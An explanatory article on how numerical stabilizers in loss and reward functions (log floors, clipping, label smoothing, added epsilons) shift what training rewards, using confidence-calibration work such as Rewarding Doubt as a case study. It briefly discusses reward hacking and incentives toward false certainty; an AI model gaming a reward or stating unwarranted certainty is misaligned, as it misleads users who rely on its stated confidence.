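# How numerical stabilizers in training objectives change what models are rewarded for

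## Training objectives, incentives and stabilizers

Training a machine-learning model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to improve a score calculated by a formula called the training objective. Papers usually print a simple version of this formula, but running it on real hardware can cause problems. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, division by zero gives no usable result, and one extreme example can throw off every parameter at once. Programmers therefore add stabilizers, which are changes to a loss, a reward or an update that keep training numerically stable, such as a floor, a cap, a clip or a small added constant. Training may then improve a slightly different quantity from the printed one, called the effective objective, and the behavior that scores best under it may not be what the designers intended.

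### Loss and gradient

A loss is an objective that training reduces. Its gradient contains one slope per parameter, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Each training step moves every parameter a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss, as given by its slope. Because the loss affects the model only through these slopes, two losses with different values but identical slopes train a model identically.

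Most classifiers and language models train on the log loss, or cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability q that the model gave to what actually happened. The log score is the same quantity without the minus sign. The loss is 0.69 when q is 0.5, 4.6 when q is 0.01 and 13.8 when q is one in a million. Its slope, −1/q, grows much faster in magnitude and is −2, −100 and −1,000,000 at those probabilities. At q = 0 both the loss and the slope are infinite.

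PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, prevents infinite losses in *BCELoss*, its loss for yes/no predictions, by holding every logarithm at −100 or above. Its documentation gives two reasons. An infinite loss would put an infinite term in the gradient. The loss also multiplies the logarithm for the outcome that did not occur by zero, and zero times infinity is undefined. The floor corresponds to a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and the smallest positive number that single-precision arithmetic can hold is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the floor affects almost nothing except exact zeros. A floor at a probability of 0.01 would change the loss whenever the model gave the actual outcome a probability below 1%.

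### Scoring rules that reward honesty

Forecasters worked out the theory of such scores long before language models existed. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace it to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a weather forecasting score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". A scoring rule takes a stated probability and an outcome and returns a number. The rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. It is strictly proper if no other stated probability does as well, and weakly proper if others can tie.

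The log score is strictly proper, and for a yes/no event the proof is short. Let p be the true probability of "yes" and q the stated one. The expected log score is

p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q).

The slope of the expected score in q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which simplifies to (p − q) / (q(1 − q)). For any q strictly between 0 and 1, the denominator is positive, so the slope has the sign of p − q. The expected score therefore rises while q is below p and falls once q is above it, so the only maximum is at the honest probability, q = p. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) proves the same result but excludes q = 0 and q = 1, because the expectation is not well defined there. Code cannot always avoid those values, and however the programmer handles them becomes part of the effective objective.

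Other rules behave differently. Suppose, for example, that an event has a true probability of 0.7. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the absolute loss is the absolute value of that difference. The zero–one loss is 1 if the forecast and the outcome are on opposite sides of 50%, and 0 otherwise. The expected losses are as follows (lower is better).

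| Stated probability | Log loss | Brier score | Absolute loss | Zero–one loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.632 | 0.220 | 0.460 | 0.300 |
| 0.70 (honest) | 0.611 | 0.210 | 0.420 | 0.300 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 | 0.250 | 0.340 | 0.300 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.294 | 0.304 | 0.300 |
| 1.00 | infinite | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

The log loss and the Brier score both favor honesty, but false certainty makes the log loss infinite and raises the Brier score only 0.09 above the honest score. The absolute loss is improper because the best statement under it is always 0 or 1, whichever is nearer the true probability, a result that the teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) sets as an exercise. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) uses the zero–one loss as the standard example of a weakly proper loss, since it gives the same score to all forecasts on the same side of the threshold.

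Machete (2012) proved in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* that the Brier score penalizes errors of equal size equally in either direction, whereas the log score penalizes the more cautious error less. If the true probability is 0.7, stating 0.9 and stating 0.5 both give an expected Brier score of 0.25, but the expected log loss is 0.765 for 0.9 and 0.693 for 0.5.

People accept the log score's infinite penalty, even though bounded strictly proper rules exist, partly because the score depends only on the probability given to what happened. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) cites Bernardo's 1979 result that any proper rule with this property must be equivalent to the log score. (With only two outcomes, the property doesn't narrow the choice of rule, since one probability fixes the other.) The Brier score is bounded but needs the whole distribution. So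 a programmer who simply cuts off the log score's tail cannot expect to keep all of its good properties.

### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated when stated confidence matches observed frequency, so that it rains on about 70% of the days that carried a 70% forecast. A forecaster whose probabilities are more extreme than the frequencies justify is overconfident. The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo and colleagues used as their main measure in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). To compute it, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of all predictions:

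ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

In a toy example, Pavlovic (2025), *Understanding Model Calibration*, sorts predictions for nine animal pictures into five confidence bins. The top bin holds three predictions with an average confidence of 0.87, and two of them are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is therefore 0.20. Because the bin holds a third of the predictions, it contributes 0.067 to a total expected calibration error of about 0.104.

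ECE depends on where the bins lie, and because it uses absolute gaps, it does not separate overconfidence from underconfidence. A model can also have an ECE of zero without distinguishing between cases. In Pavlovic's example, seven of ten pictures show cats, and the model answers "cat, 70%" every time. For this reason, some researchers also report a Brier score or log loss, which reflect both calibration and how well the model distinguishes between cases.

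### Reward, policy and advantage

In the settings above, the training data contain the right answer. Reinforcement learning does without it. The model produces a response, and a person, a program or another model assigns it a number, the reward. The model in this role is called the policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to actions; for a language model the actions are the next tokens, the word fragments from which it builds text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the family of methods known as policy gradients to one update:

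change in θ ∝ A × ∇ log π(a | s).

Here θ is the parameters, and π(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more likely. A is the advantage, which measures how much better the action turned out than the policy's average. A positive advantage makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, earning 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. If it gets two right, its average is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25.

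Subtracting an average reward does not change the objective in expectation, because probabilities must sum to one and an equal adjustment to every action cancels out. Lambert notes that a baseline that does not depend on the action taken makes the updates less noisy without changing the expected gradient. PPO and GRPO, which are widely used for language models, both use advantages. PPO estimates the average with a second network, while GRPO calculates it from several responses to the same prompt.

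Other ways of weighting responses do change the objective. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, studied rewards based only on whether an answer is right or wrong, and asked which function of t, the probability of a correct answer, each algorithm optimizes. Plain REINFORCE, the oldest policy-gradient method, optimizes t itself. A method that discards the wrong answers and averages over the right ones optimizes something close to log t. The slope of log t is 100 at t = 0.01 and 2 at t = 0.5, so this method gives a small gain on a hard question fifty times the weight of the same gain on a question the model gets right half the time, even though its reward contains no logarithm. Designers usually justify such weights as a way to reduce noise.

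It is less clear how much this matters. Every increasing function of t is maximized by putting all the probability on correct answers, so a sufficiently flexible model trained to completion would end up the same whichever function was used. Davis and Recht compare the choice of function to the choice between two standard classification losses, and they concede that its practical effect across many questions is hard to guess. Real models do not reach the maximum on every question, and the weighting could make a difference on the questions where they fall short.

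### What "incentive" means

Here, "incentive" refers only to expected scores. A training setup contains an incentive for overconfidence if it gives a false 100% a better expected score than an honest 97%. This does not imply that the model wants a high score, or represents the score at all.

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues for this distinction. In one example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do this. Those computations concern trash, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that the robot will come to care about the button. A related essay, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, observes that quite different motives can produce behavior that does well in training. Analyzing the effective objective can therefore show which behavior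 training favors, but not the motive behind it. Reward hacking, in which a model earns high measured reward through behavior its designers did not want, doesn't require any particular motive.

### Three ways a stabilizer can matter

A stabilizer can move the optimum, so that the behavior that scores best under the effective objective differs from the one that scores best under the written formula. Replacing the Brier score with the absolute loss has the same effect. Longer and better training makes the distortion worse because it brings the model closer to the wrong target.

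(b) It can leave the optimum unchanged but let other behaviors tie with it, as in the zero–one column of the table. Training then doesn't select among the tied behaviors, so chance or habits left over from earlier training will determine which one the model ends up with.

(c) A stabilizer can bias the updates without changing the written objective. Suppose nine examples each push a parameter up by 1 and a tenth pushes it down by 20. The average push is downward. If the code caps the size of each push at 1, the average becomes upward, even though the objective and the behavior that scores best under it are unchanged. This bias accumulates over many steps, whereas ordinary noise in the updates averages out.

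A stabilizer may fall under more than one of these headings, depending on the range of values it is applied to. How often it acts also matters. PyTorch's floor of −100 technically changes the log loss, but in practice it has no effect on a model that never outputs a probability of exactly zero.

### A stabilizer that changes nothing

Some stabilizers pass all three tests. The standard example is in the softmax, the function that turns a model's raw outputs, called logits, into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. The exponential becomes too large for a computer to store at a logit of about 11 in half precision, 88.7 in single and 710 in double (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019, *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*).

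For logits of 12, 11 and 10, the exponentials are about 162,755, 59,874 and 22,026. Dividing each by their total, 244,655, gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. In half precision the first exponential overflows, because the largest number available is about 65,500. Subtracting the largest logit from all three first avoids this. The logits become 0, −1 and −2, their exponentials are 1, 0.368 and 0.135, and dividing by the new total, 1.503, gives the same probabilities. The subtraction divides the top and bottom of every fraction by e¹², which cancels. The probabilities are unchanged for any logits, so the gradients and the training objective are unchanged too. Blanchard and colleagues found the shifted version about as accurate as the original, and *Online normalizer calculation for softmax* (2018) reports that all the major deep-learning frameworks use it.

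Shifting the logits can also make a log floor unnecessary. If code computes a log-probability directly from the shifted logits, the result is finite even when the probability itself is too small to store.

However, the subtraction cancels exactly only in exact arithmetic. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, investigated a long-standing fault in which the loss of a GPT-2 language model exploded after several thousand training steps in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. When several logits tied for the largest, subtracting the maximum turned each of their exponentials into exactly 1, and the rounding errors in later sums tended to fall in the same direction. These errors built up in the weights until training collapsed. Qiu and Yao fixed this by subtracting a different constant whenever there was a tie, which leaves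 the softmax mathematically unchanged, and training then ran for 600,000 steps without an explosion. They studied one failure in one family of models, but it shows that rounding alone can make a mathematically harmless stabilizer produce biased updates, case (c).

### The main families

Most stabilizers whose effects on behavior researchers have examined belong to one of five families.

- Log floors and probability clipping hold a probability, its logarithm, or the ratio of its new value to its old one within a fixed range.
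- Label smoothing lowers the training target for the right answer from 100% to something slightly less and spreads the remainder over the other answers.
- Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient whose overall length exceeds a limit, such as the limit of 1.0 in Qiu and Yao's experiments.
- Reward clipping cuts off rewards above or below set values before the algorithm learns from them.
- Normalizing constants are small numbers added to a denominator to prevent division by zero, like the one that *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) includes when it divides GRPO's advantages by the spread of the rewards.

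## A floor inside the logarithm: training a language model to state its confidence

Language models that state a confidence with each answer usually overstate it. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Stangel, Bani-Harouni and colleagues (2025) used the log score as a reward to train a model to state its confidence honestly. A model that claims certainty and is wrong gets a log score of minus infinity, which would ruin a training update, so they put a floor of 0.001 inside the logarithm. The work appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations as Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026).

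The floor sets the probability of being right above which a model maximizes its expected reward by claiming certainty. Three versions of the floor look almost the same in code but reward different forecasts.

### How the training worked

Stangel and colleagues trained a language model to answer factual questions and follow each answer with a whole number from 0 (certain the answer is wrong) to 10 (certain it is right). They divided this number by ten to get a stated probability q, and set the reward to log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. This is the log score for the event "this answer is right", so the expected reward is highest when q equals p, the true probability of that event.

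They chose reinforcement learning because nobody can observe p. A grader can check whether an answer is right, but ordinary supervised training would need an artificially constructed target probability for every question. With a proper scoring rule as the reward, PPO, the algorithm they used, can train on right-or-wrong outcomes alone.

The model wrote its answer in one step and its confidence in another. Stangel and colleagues trained only the second step, so accuracy hardly changed. They rescaled the reward to run from −1 to 1, gave −3 for a response in the wrong format, and added 0.25 for a right answer to discourage the model from deliberately answering wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Neither the bonus nor the rescaling affects which stated confidence earns the highest reward for a given answer, because the bonus doesn't depend on the confidence and the rescaling stretches and shifts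 all the scores alike.

### What the training changed

Before training, Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama model gave most answers a confidence of 8 or more. On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, its expected calibration error was 0.346, meaning its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 35 percentage points on average. Training cut the error to 0.023 and spread the stated confidences over a much wider range. For a model trained on QAMPARI, where each question has several right answers, the error on that dataset fell from 0.532 to 0.082.

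Stangel and colleagues also measured AUROC, the chance that a right answer receives a higher confidence than a wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and their model reached 0.859 on TriviaQA. A rival method, which trained a small separate network to predict correctness from the model's internal activations, had a slightly lower calibration error (0.019) but a lower AUROC (0.817).

The gains varied by model and dataset. Calibration error fell from 0.277 to 0.026 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.533 to 0.148 for the smaller Qwen 2.5 3B. For a model trained on trivia, the error fell from 0.448 to 0.115 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions it had not trained on. Its calibration did not improve on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions (0.282 before, 0.293 after), although its confidences separated right from wrong answers better.

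### A misprint in the formula

Stangel and colleagues write in the main text that they limited q to between 0.001 and 0.999. In the appendices, however, they print the reward as

log(max(q, ε)) for a right answer, and log(min(1 − q, 1 − ε)) for a wrong one,

with ε = 0.001. The expression for wrong answers guards the wrong end of the range. If the model states 10 and is wrong, then 1 − q is zero, the minimum of 0 and 0.999 is still zero, and the logarithm is still minus infinity. If the model states 0 and is wrong, the logarithm needs no protection, yet the formula replaces 1 with 0.999. A working floor would use max(1 − q, ε).

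The experiments almost certainly used the limits in the text. Without them, the lowest reward would be minus infinity, which makes it impossible to rescale the reward to run from −1 to 1, and a single wrong answer given with a confidence of 10 would have broken the training run.

The group's only comment on side effects is in the appendices. Clipping gives all confidences between 0 and ε the same reward, and does the same at the top of the range, so the model cannot learn to distinguish between confidences within either range. Stangel and colleagues argue that practitioners can ignore this if ε is small enough.

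That is a fair description of a continuous scale. On a scale of eleven whole numbers, though, the bottom range contains only "0" and the top range only "10", so no two permitted answers tie. The floor also sets the penalty for a wrong "10" on this scale, which the comment doesn't cover.

### The price of a "10"

With the limits from the text, a "10" counts as 0.999 and a "9" as 0.9. If the answer is right, "10" earns log(0.999/0.9) = 0.104 more than "9". If the answer is wrong, "10" earns log(0.1/0.001) = 4.605 less. So "10" has the better expected reward when

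0.104 × p > 4.605 × (1 − p),

that is, when the odds of being right are better than about 44 to 1, or p is above 97.8%. For any other floor ε below 0.1, the gain is log((1 − ε)/0.9) and the loss is log(0.1/ε).

| Floor | Log score of a wrong "10" | "10" beats "9" when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −3.0 | 92.8% |
| 0.02 | −3.9 | 95.0% |
| 0.001 | −6.9 | 97.8% |
| One in a million | −13.8 | 99.1% |
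| Logarithm held at −100, as in PyTorch | −100 | 99.9% |
| None | minus infinity | never |

Without a floor, the model should say "10" only when it cannot be wrong. With a floor of 0.001, it should say "10" whenever it expects to be wrong less than about once in 45 answers. With a floor of 0.05, it could be wrong once in 14 answers and still do best by saying "10". With either floor, a user who takes "10" to mean certainty, as it is defined, would be misled.

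A larger floor can make the reported confidence more accurate. Suppose an answer has a 99% chance of being right. With a floor of one in a million, the best report is "9", which understates the probability by nine points, while "10" would overstate it by one. The model has to round, and a very large or infinite penalty for a wrong "10" makes it round down for almost every probability between 90% and 100%. Under the Brier score, the best report is always the nearest available number, so it switches from "9" to "10" at 95%. A floor of about 0.02 makes the log score switch at the same place. On this coarse scale, a floor twenty times as large as the one in the experiments would have given more accurate reports near the top.

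Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove a related result for a family of proper rewards. When the model must choose from a fixed list of confidences, the best choice is the nearest one above or below the true probability. Which of the two is better depends on the shape of the reward, and near certainty the floor largely determines that shape.

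A finer scale reduces the problem. If the model could state whole percentages, a floor of 0.001 would give "100" a higher expected reward than "99" only when the chance of being correct was above 99.6%. But with a floor of 0.05, every report from 95 to 100 would earn the same reward, and the loss of distinctions that Stangel and colleagues describe would then occur.

### How strong the incentive is

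The rescaled rewards give a sense of how much these differences can affect training. If the rescaling is linear, a correct answer earns 1.00 with a stated confidence of 10 and 0.97 with a 9, before the bonus for correctness. A wrong answer earns −1.00 with a 10 and 0.33 with a 9.

When an answer has a 97% chance of being right, just under the 97.8% threshold, "9" earns only 0.011 more than "10" on average. "10" earns 0.03 more when the answer is right, but 1.33 less when it is wrong, which happens about one time in 33. PPO has to detect a small average difference among occasional large losses, so a model may start stating "10" at a probability somewhat above or below 97.8%, depending on how many such answers appear in training and how much its updates fluctuate.

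A smaller floor also widens the full range of the log score, so rescaling that range to run from −1 to 1 shrinks every other difference. Lowering the floor from 0.001 to one in a million would roughly halve the reward for choosing correctly between a "6" and a "7". A programmer who changed the floor expecting to affect only extreme confidences would also change the strength of the training signal across the rest of the scale.

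Stangel and colleagues did not vary the floor in their experiments, so these effects are derived from the formula, not measured. With the floor they chose, the thresholds imply that a perfectly trained model's answers marked "10" would be right at least 97.8% of the time, a gap of at most 2.2 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy. Rounding would matter more, because "9" is the best report for any probability of being right between about 85.5% and 97.8%. Neither effect could account for the error of 0.148 that remained in Qwen 2.5 3B.

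Tan and colleagues, who describe the *Rewarding Doubt* reward as a clipped log loss, provide some indirect evidence that such details matter. They trained models with several rewards that all make honesty optimal but penalize overconfidence and underconfidence differently. One gives q for a right answer and q + log(1 − q) for a wrong one, so it has the log score's unlimited penalty for false certainty. They place this reward at the underconfident end of their spectrum, and in their experiments a reward's position tended to predict the bias it produced. Since an unlimited penalty near certainty is associated with lower stated confidence, limiting that penalty with a floor should push confidence upward. But the rewards they compared also differed in other ways, so their experiments did not isolate the effect of the floor.

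### Three ways to write the floor

Floored log scores date back to at least 1966, when Shuford, Albert and Massengill described a "truncated logarithmic scoring system" in work on tests that ask students to state probabilities for their answers. Tan and colleagues credit the same paper with studying a constant bonus for correct answers, which *Rewarding Doubt* also uses.

A programmer can truncate the logarithm in at least three ways. The choice matters when a model can state any probability, but hardly matters on the 0-to-10 scale. With a floor of 0.001, for example, clipping both ends of the range and flooring only the observed outcome both put the threshold for answering "10" at about 97.8%.

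**Clipping both ends** moves the stated probability q into the range from ε to 1 − ε before taking the ordinary log score. If the true probability p lies in that range, the best report is still q = p. If p is above 1 − ε, the expected score rises until q reaches 1 − ε and is flat from there to 1, so the honest report earns the same expected score as a claim of certainty. The same happens near zero. For a yes/no event, this turns a strictly proper scoring rule into a weakly proper one. With ε = 0.001, a forecaster whose true probability is 99.95% gets the same expected score for saying 99.9%, 99.95% or 100%.

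**Flooring the observed outcome.** The code takes the probability that the forecast gave the actual outcome and raises it to ε if it is lower. If the forecast gives an event probability q, the score is log(max(q, ε)) when the event occurs and log(max(1 − q, ε)) when it does not. The code sets no upper limit on this probability, so a forecast of q = 0 gets a perfect score of zero if the event does not occur.

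This produces an actual preference for false certainty. Take a rare event with true probability p. A forecaster who calls it impossible has an expected score of p log ε, because the floor limits the loss when the event occurs. If p is at or above the floor, an honest forecaster's expected score is p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p). Calling the event impossible is therefore better when

p log(p/ε) < −(1 − p) log(1 − p).

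For small p, the right-hand side is approximately p. Dividing both sides by p leaves log(p/ε) < 1, so the condition is p < e × ε, where e is about 2.718. With a floor of 0.001, the model gets a higher expected score by calling an event impossible when its chance is below about 0.27%.

| True chance | Expected score, honest | Expected score, "impossible" | Better report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | −0.00395 | −0.00345 | "impossible" |
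| 0.2% | −0.01443 | −0.01382 | "impossible" |
| 0.3% | −0.02042 | −0.02072 | honest |

In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove part of this result. They trained a language model to search news articles and forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket, and they show in an appendix that a log score with a floor of 0.001 is not proper. Their counterexample is an event whose probability is below the floor, as in the first row of the table. If the event occurs, the honest forecast and a forecast of zero get the same score. If it doesn't occur, the forecast of zero scores slightly better, so its average score is higher. They note that the floored and ideal scores are equal whenever the forecast gave the observed outcome a probability at or above the floor, but that this isn't enough to keep the honest forecast optimal.

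The gain in each of these cases is less than a thousandth of a point, which makes the problem look academic. It can become much larger when a question has many possible outcomes. Suppose a contest has one favorite with an 80% chance and 100 outsiders with a 0.2% chance each. The honest forecast has an expected score of

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.002 = −1.421.

A forecaster who gives the favorite 100% has an expected score of

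0.8 × log 1 + 0.2 × log 0.001 = −1.382,

which is better. Each outsider is rare enough for the floor to make ignoring it worthwhile, and together they account for a fifth of the probability. The best-scoring behavior here includes a claim of certainty that is wrong one time in five.

Capping high probabilities at 0.999 as well would not solve this. In a yes/no forecast, the cap removes the advantage of moving the last small amount of probability to the likelier outcome. With many outcomes, the forecaster can still gain by moving probability from the outsiders to a favorite that is well below the cap. The contest's false forecast would still score −1.382 to three decimal places. So clipping both ends is safe for yes/no events but may not be for questions with three or more answers.

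**Adding epsilon inside the logarithm.** Some code uses log(q + ε) and log(1 − q + ε), so neither logarithm ever receives a zero. The expected score is p log(q + ε) + (1 − p) log(1 − q + ε). Setting its slope to zero gives

p / (q + ε) = (1 − p) / (1 − q + ε),

and solving for q gives

q = p + ε(2p − 1).

The correction is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it, so it moves the best report further from 50% than the true probability. With ε = 0.001, the best report for a true 97% is 97.1%. With ε = 0.05, a true 90% becomes 94%, and anything above about 95.5% becomes 100% because the formula gives a value above 1. Unlike the other two versions, this one changes the best report for almost every probability, but never by more than ε.

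### Why rare events can stop contributing to training

The comparison so far has been between finished forecasts, but a supervised classifier learns its forecasts by following gradients. A floor can remove the gradient on the examples where the classifier is most wrong.

With an ordinary log score, the slope for an event that occurs is 1/q, so the push toward a higher probability grows as q falls. With a hard floor, the score is log(max(q, ε)), which is constant below ε and so has zero slope there. If ε is 0.001, the slope is about 900 for an event the model gave a 0.11% chance and zero for one it gave a 0.09% chance.

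Suppose an event occurs in 3 of every 1,000 cases, and the model currently gives it a probability of 0.05%, one-sixth of the true rate. The table shows the slopes summed over 1,000 cases, with ε = 0.001.

| Version of the log score | Upward push from 3 occurrences | Downward push from 997 non-occurrences | Net direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 6,000 | about 1,000 | up, toward 0.3% |
| Clip both ends | 0 | 0 | no movement |
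| Floor the observed outcome | 0 | about 1,000 | down, toward 0 |
| Add epsilon | 2,000 | about 1,000 | up, toward 0.2% |

When the model's estimate starts below the floor, the effect of training depends on how the code applies the limit. If the code clips both ends, the estimate stays where it is, because the score has no slope whether or not the event occurs. If the code floors only the probability of the observed outcome, every non-occurrence still lowers the estimate and no occurrence raises it. The expected score then has two peaks, one at the honest forecast and one at zero, and the estimate drifts toward zero even though, at a true chance of 0.3%, the honest forecast would score better.

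Classifiers usually adjust q through a logit, which multiplies all the slopes in a row of the table by q(1 − q). The directions remain as shown, but the added epsilon is less effective than it looks. When a very unlikely event occurs, the upward push on the logit is about 1 with the ordinary log loss, however small q is. With epsilon added, the push is about q/(q + ε), which never reaches zero but falls to one half when q equals ε and to about 1% when q is a hundredth of ε.

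An estimate below the floor can still recover, because all examples share the model's parameters and an update from a related example may raise the probability back above ε. How often this happens depends on the model and the data, not just the formula. The estimate is most likely to stay below the floor when the event is rare and resembles nothing else in the training set.

The clipped formula can block learning when used as a loss, because its gradient is zero wherever it is flat. *Rewarding Doubt* did not have this problem because it used the formula as a reward in reinforcement learning. The algorithm multiplies the gradient of the chosen token's log-probability by the reward, without differentiating the reward. A wrong "10" received the lowest score on the scale, so it pushed the model away from saying "10" even though the reward was flat at that point.

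### What common libraries do

The standard libraries use floors far smaller than 0.001. PyTorch limits each logarithm to no less than −100, which puts a floor under the probability assigned to the observed outcome. The incentive to call events impossible therefore applies only to events with a chance below roughly 10⁻⁴³, which no dataset could distinguish from zero.

PyTorch also computes the gradient from the ordinary log loss rather than the limited one, with a small epsilon in the denominator to prevent division by zero. An event that the model gave a probability of almost zero therefore still produces a large, finite gradient when it occurs, whereas differentiating the limited logarithm gives no usable gradient. This difference came up in a PyTorch forum thread, *Own BCELoss implementation gradients deviate slightly from pytorch version*. A user working on adversarial attacks (inputs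 designed to fool a model) had rewritten the loss by hand with the same limit of −100. The losses matched, but the gradients differed slightly, and the user reported that the attacks worked much less well with the hand-written version. Another user found the cause of the gradient difference in PyTorch's source code but doubted that such a small discrepancy explained the weaker attacks. The thread ended without a test.

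Keras, the programming interface most people use with the TensorFlow library, clips probabilities to between ε and 1 − ε before taking the logarithm. The documentation for TensorFlow's *tf.keras.backend.set_epsilon* gives the default value of this "fuzz factor" as 10⁻⁷. Programmers can change it with one line, but the setting applies throughout Keras, so someone who raises it to fix an unrelated division by zero may also raise the floor in the loss. At the default value, the floor affects a yes/no classifier only when it gives an event less than one chance in ten million. This requires a logit below about −16, which is rare, but a badly overconfident classifier can produce one for a mislabeled or unusual example.

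The *binarycrossentropy* function in Flux, a library for the Julia language, adds epsilon inside both logarithms. The default epsilon depends on the precision of the numbers in use and is about 10⁻⁷ in single precision. At that setting, the best report is too extreme by at most about one part in ten million, which is too small for any calibration test to detect. A user who passed ε = 0.05 would get the distortion worked out above, where the best report is certainty whenever the true probability is over 95.5%.

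The Flux documentation recommends a different function, which computes the loss directly from the logit z. For an event that occurs, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᶻ). It is finite for every z and its gradient never exceeds 1 in size, so the loss needs no floor and remains strictly proper.

That option doesn't exist for a confidence that a model states in words. A "10" means a probability of exactly 1, whatever logits the model used to choose the token, so its log score has to be either infinite or floored. A designer can leave certainty off the scale, for instance by capping confidence at 99%, or choose a floor with the resulting threshold in mind. Ye and colleagues instead used the Brier score for their main training and kept the log score for an experiment on normalizing rewards. The Brier score is finite at 0 and 1, and a forecast that differs from the true probabilities scores worse on average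 than the honest one by the squared distance between them. In the contest with one favorite and 100 outsiders, claiming certainty scores 0.04 worse on average than the honest forecast.

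## Label smoothing: rewarding a model for holding back

Label smoothing sets the training label for the correct answer slightly below 100% and keeps the log loss formula the same. This penalizes the model for being certain even when it is right, whereas a floor inside the logarithm limits the penalty for being certain and wrong.

Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) introduced label smoothing for image classifiers in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*. With an ordinary label, the log loss falls as the probability of the right class approaches 1, but no finite gap between that class's logit and the others minimizes it, so training keeps widening the gap. The researchers saw two problems with this. A network that learns to give every training label full probability may do badly on new images, and a network with widely separated logits adapts slowly, because the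 gradient on each logit never exceeds 1 in size.

"Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision" tested label smoothing on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs. Each label kept 90% of its weight on the right class and spread 10% evenly over all 1,000 classes. The error rate fell from 23.1% to 22.8%. The gain was small, but label smoothing added almost no computation, and it became a routine part of training recipes.

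### The best report under smoothed labels

Suppose there are K possible answers and the smoothing rate is α. The smoothed label gives the correct answer 1 − α + α/K and every other answer α/K. If answer k has a true probability p_k, its average smoothed label is

m_k = (1 − α)p_k + α/K.

The expected loss is minus the sum of m_k log q_k, where q_k is the probability the model states. This is the ordinary expected log loss for a world in which the true probabilities are m_k. Since the log score is strictly proper, the best report is q_k = m_k:

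q_k = (1 − α)p_k + α/K.

With two classes and α = 0.1, the best report for a true probability p is 0.9p + 0.05, which is 92.3% when p is 97% and 95% when p is 100%. Smoothing also makes the best gap between logits finite. When an answer is certainly right, the best gap between its logit and any other is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, with two classes and about 9.1 with ImageNet's thousand.

For a language model that chooses among 100,000 tokens, the uniform part gives each token a probability of one in a million. At α = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the model assigns 90.0001% to a token that is certain to come next, and 45.0001% to a token with a true probability of 50%. Tokens with a true probability below one in 100,000 are assigned more than that probability. An impossible token gets a negligible one in a million, but the uniform part adds up to 10% over the whole vocabulary. A model at this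 optimum that sampled from its own probabilities would pick a token uniformly at random about one time in ten, and would complete a 20-token sentence without such a pick 12% of the time. Text generators often discard unlikely tokens before sampling, which prevents most of these random picks.

### The mirror image

A programmer could instead leave the label at 100% and mix the uniform distribution into the prediction, so that the score for outcome k is log((1 − α)q_k + α/K). The average score is highest when the quantity inside the logarithm equals the true probability, so the best q_k is the one that becomes p_k after the mixing:

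q_k = (p_k − α/K) / (1 − α),

provided that no q_k comes out below zero. This moves the best report away from the uniform distribution, whereas smoothing the label moves it closer. The two versions differ by a few characters of code and reward opposite errors. For two classes and α = 0.1, the best reports are as follows.

| True probability | Uniform mixed into the label | Uniform mixed into the prediction |
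|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.8% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 68% | 72.2% |
| 90% | 86% | 94.4% |
| 97% | 92.3% | 100% |

Adding an epsilon inside the logarithm rewards overconfidence for the same reason, since (1 − α)q_k + α/K equals (1 − α)(q_k + ε), where ε is the small constant α/(K(1 − α)).

Mixing the uniform distribution into the prediction is the right choice when the labels are noisy and the noise rate is known. If a fraction α of the labels is replaced uniformly at random from K classes, a class with true probability p_k appears in the data with frequency (1 − α)p_k + α/K. A model whose predictions go through the same mixing scores best by predicting p_k, the probability under clean labels. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini et al., 2016) developed this "forward correction" with a full table of the probabilities that one class is mislabeled as another. In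 experiments with artificially corrupted image and text labels, it outperformed the paper's alternative method, which reweights the loss. Smoothing these labels would dilute them a second time, since the noise has already mixed in random classes.

### Answering only when confident

The formula for the best report suggests that label smoothing should do little harm to anyone who only needs to know which answers are more reliable than others. Every report is too cautious, but an answer with a higher true probability still has a higher best report.

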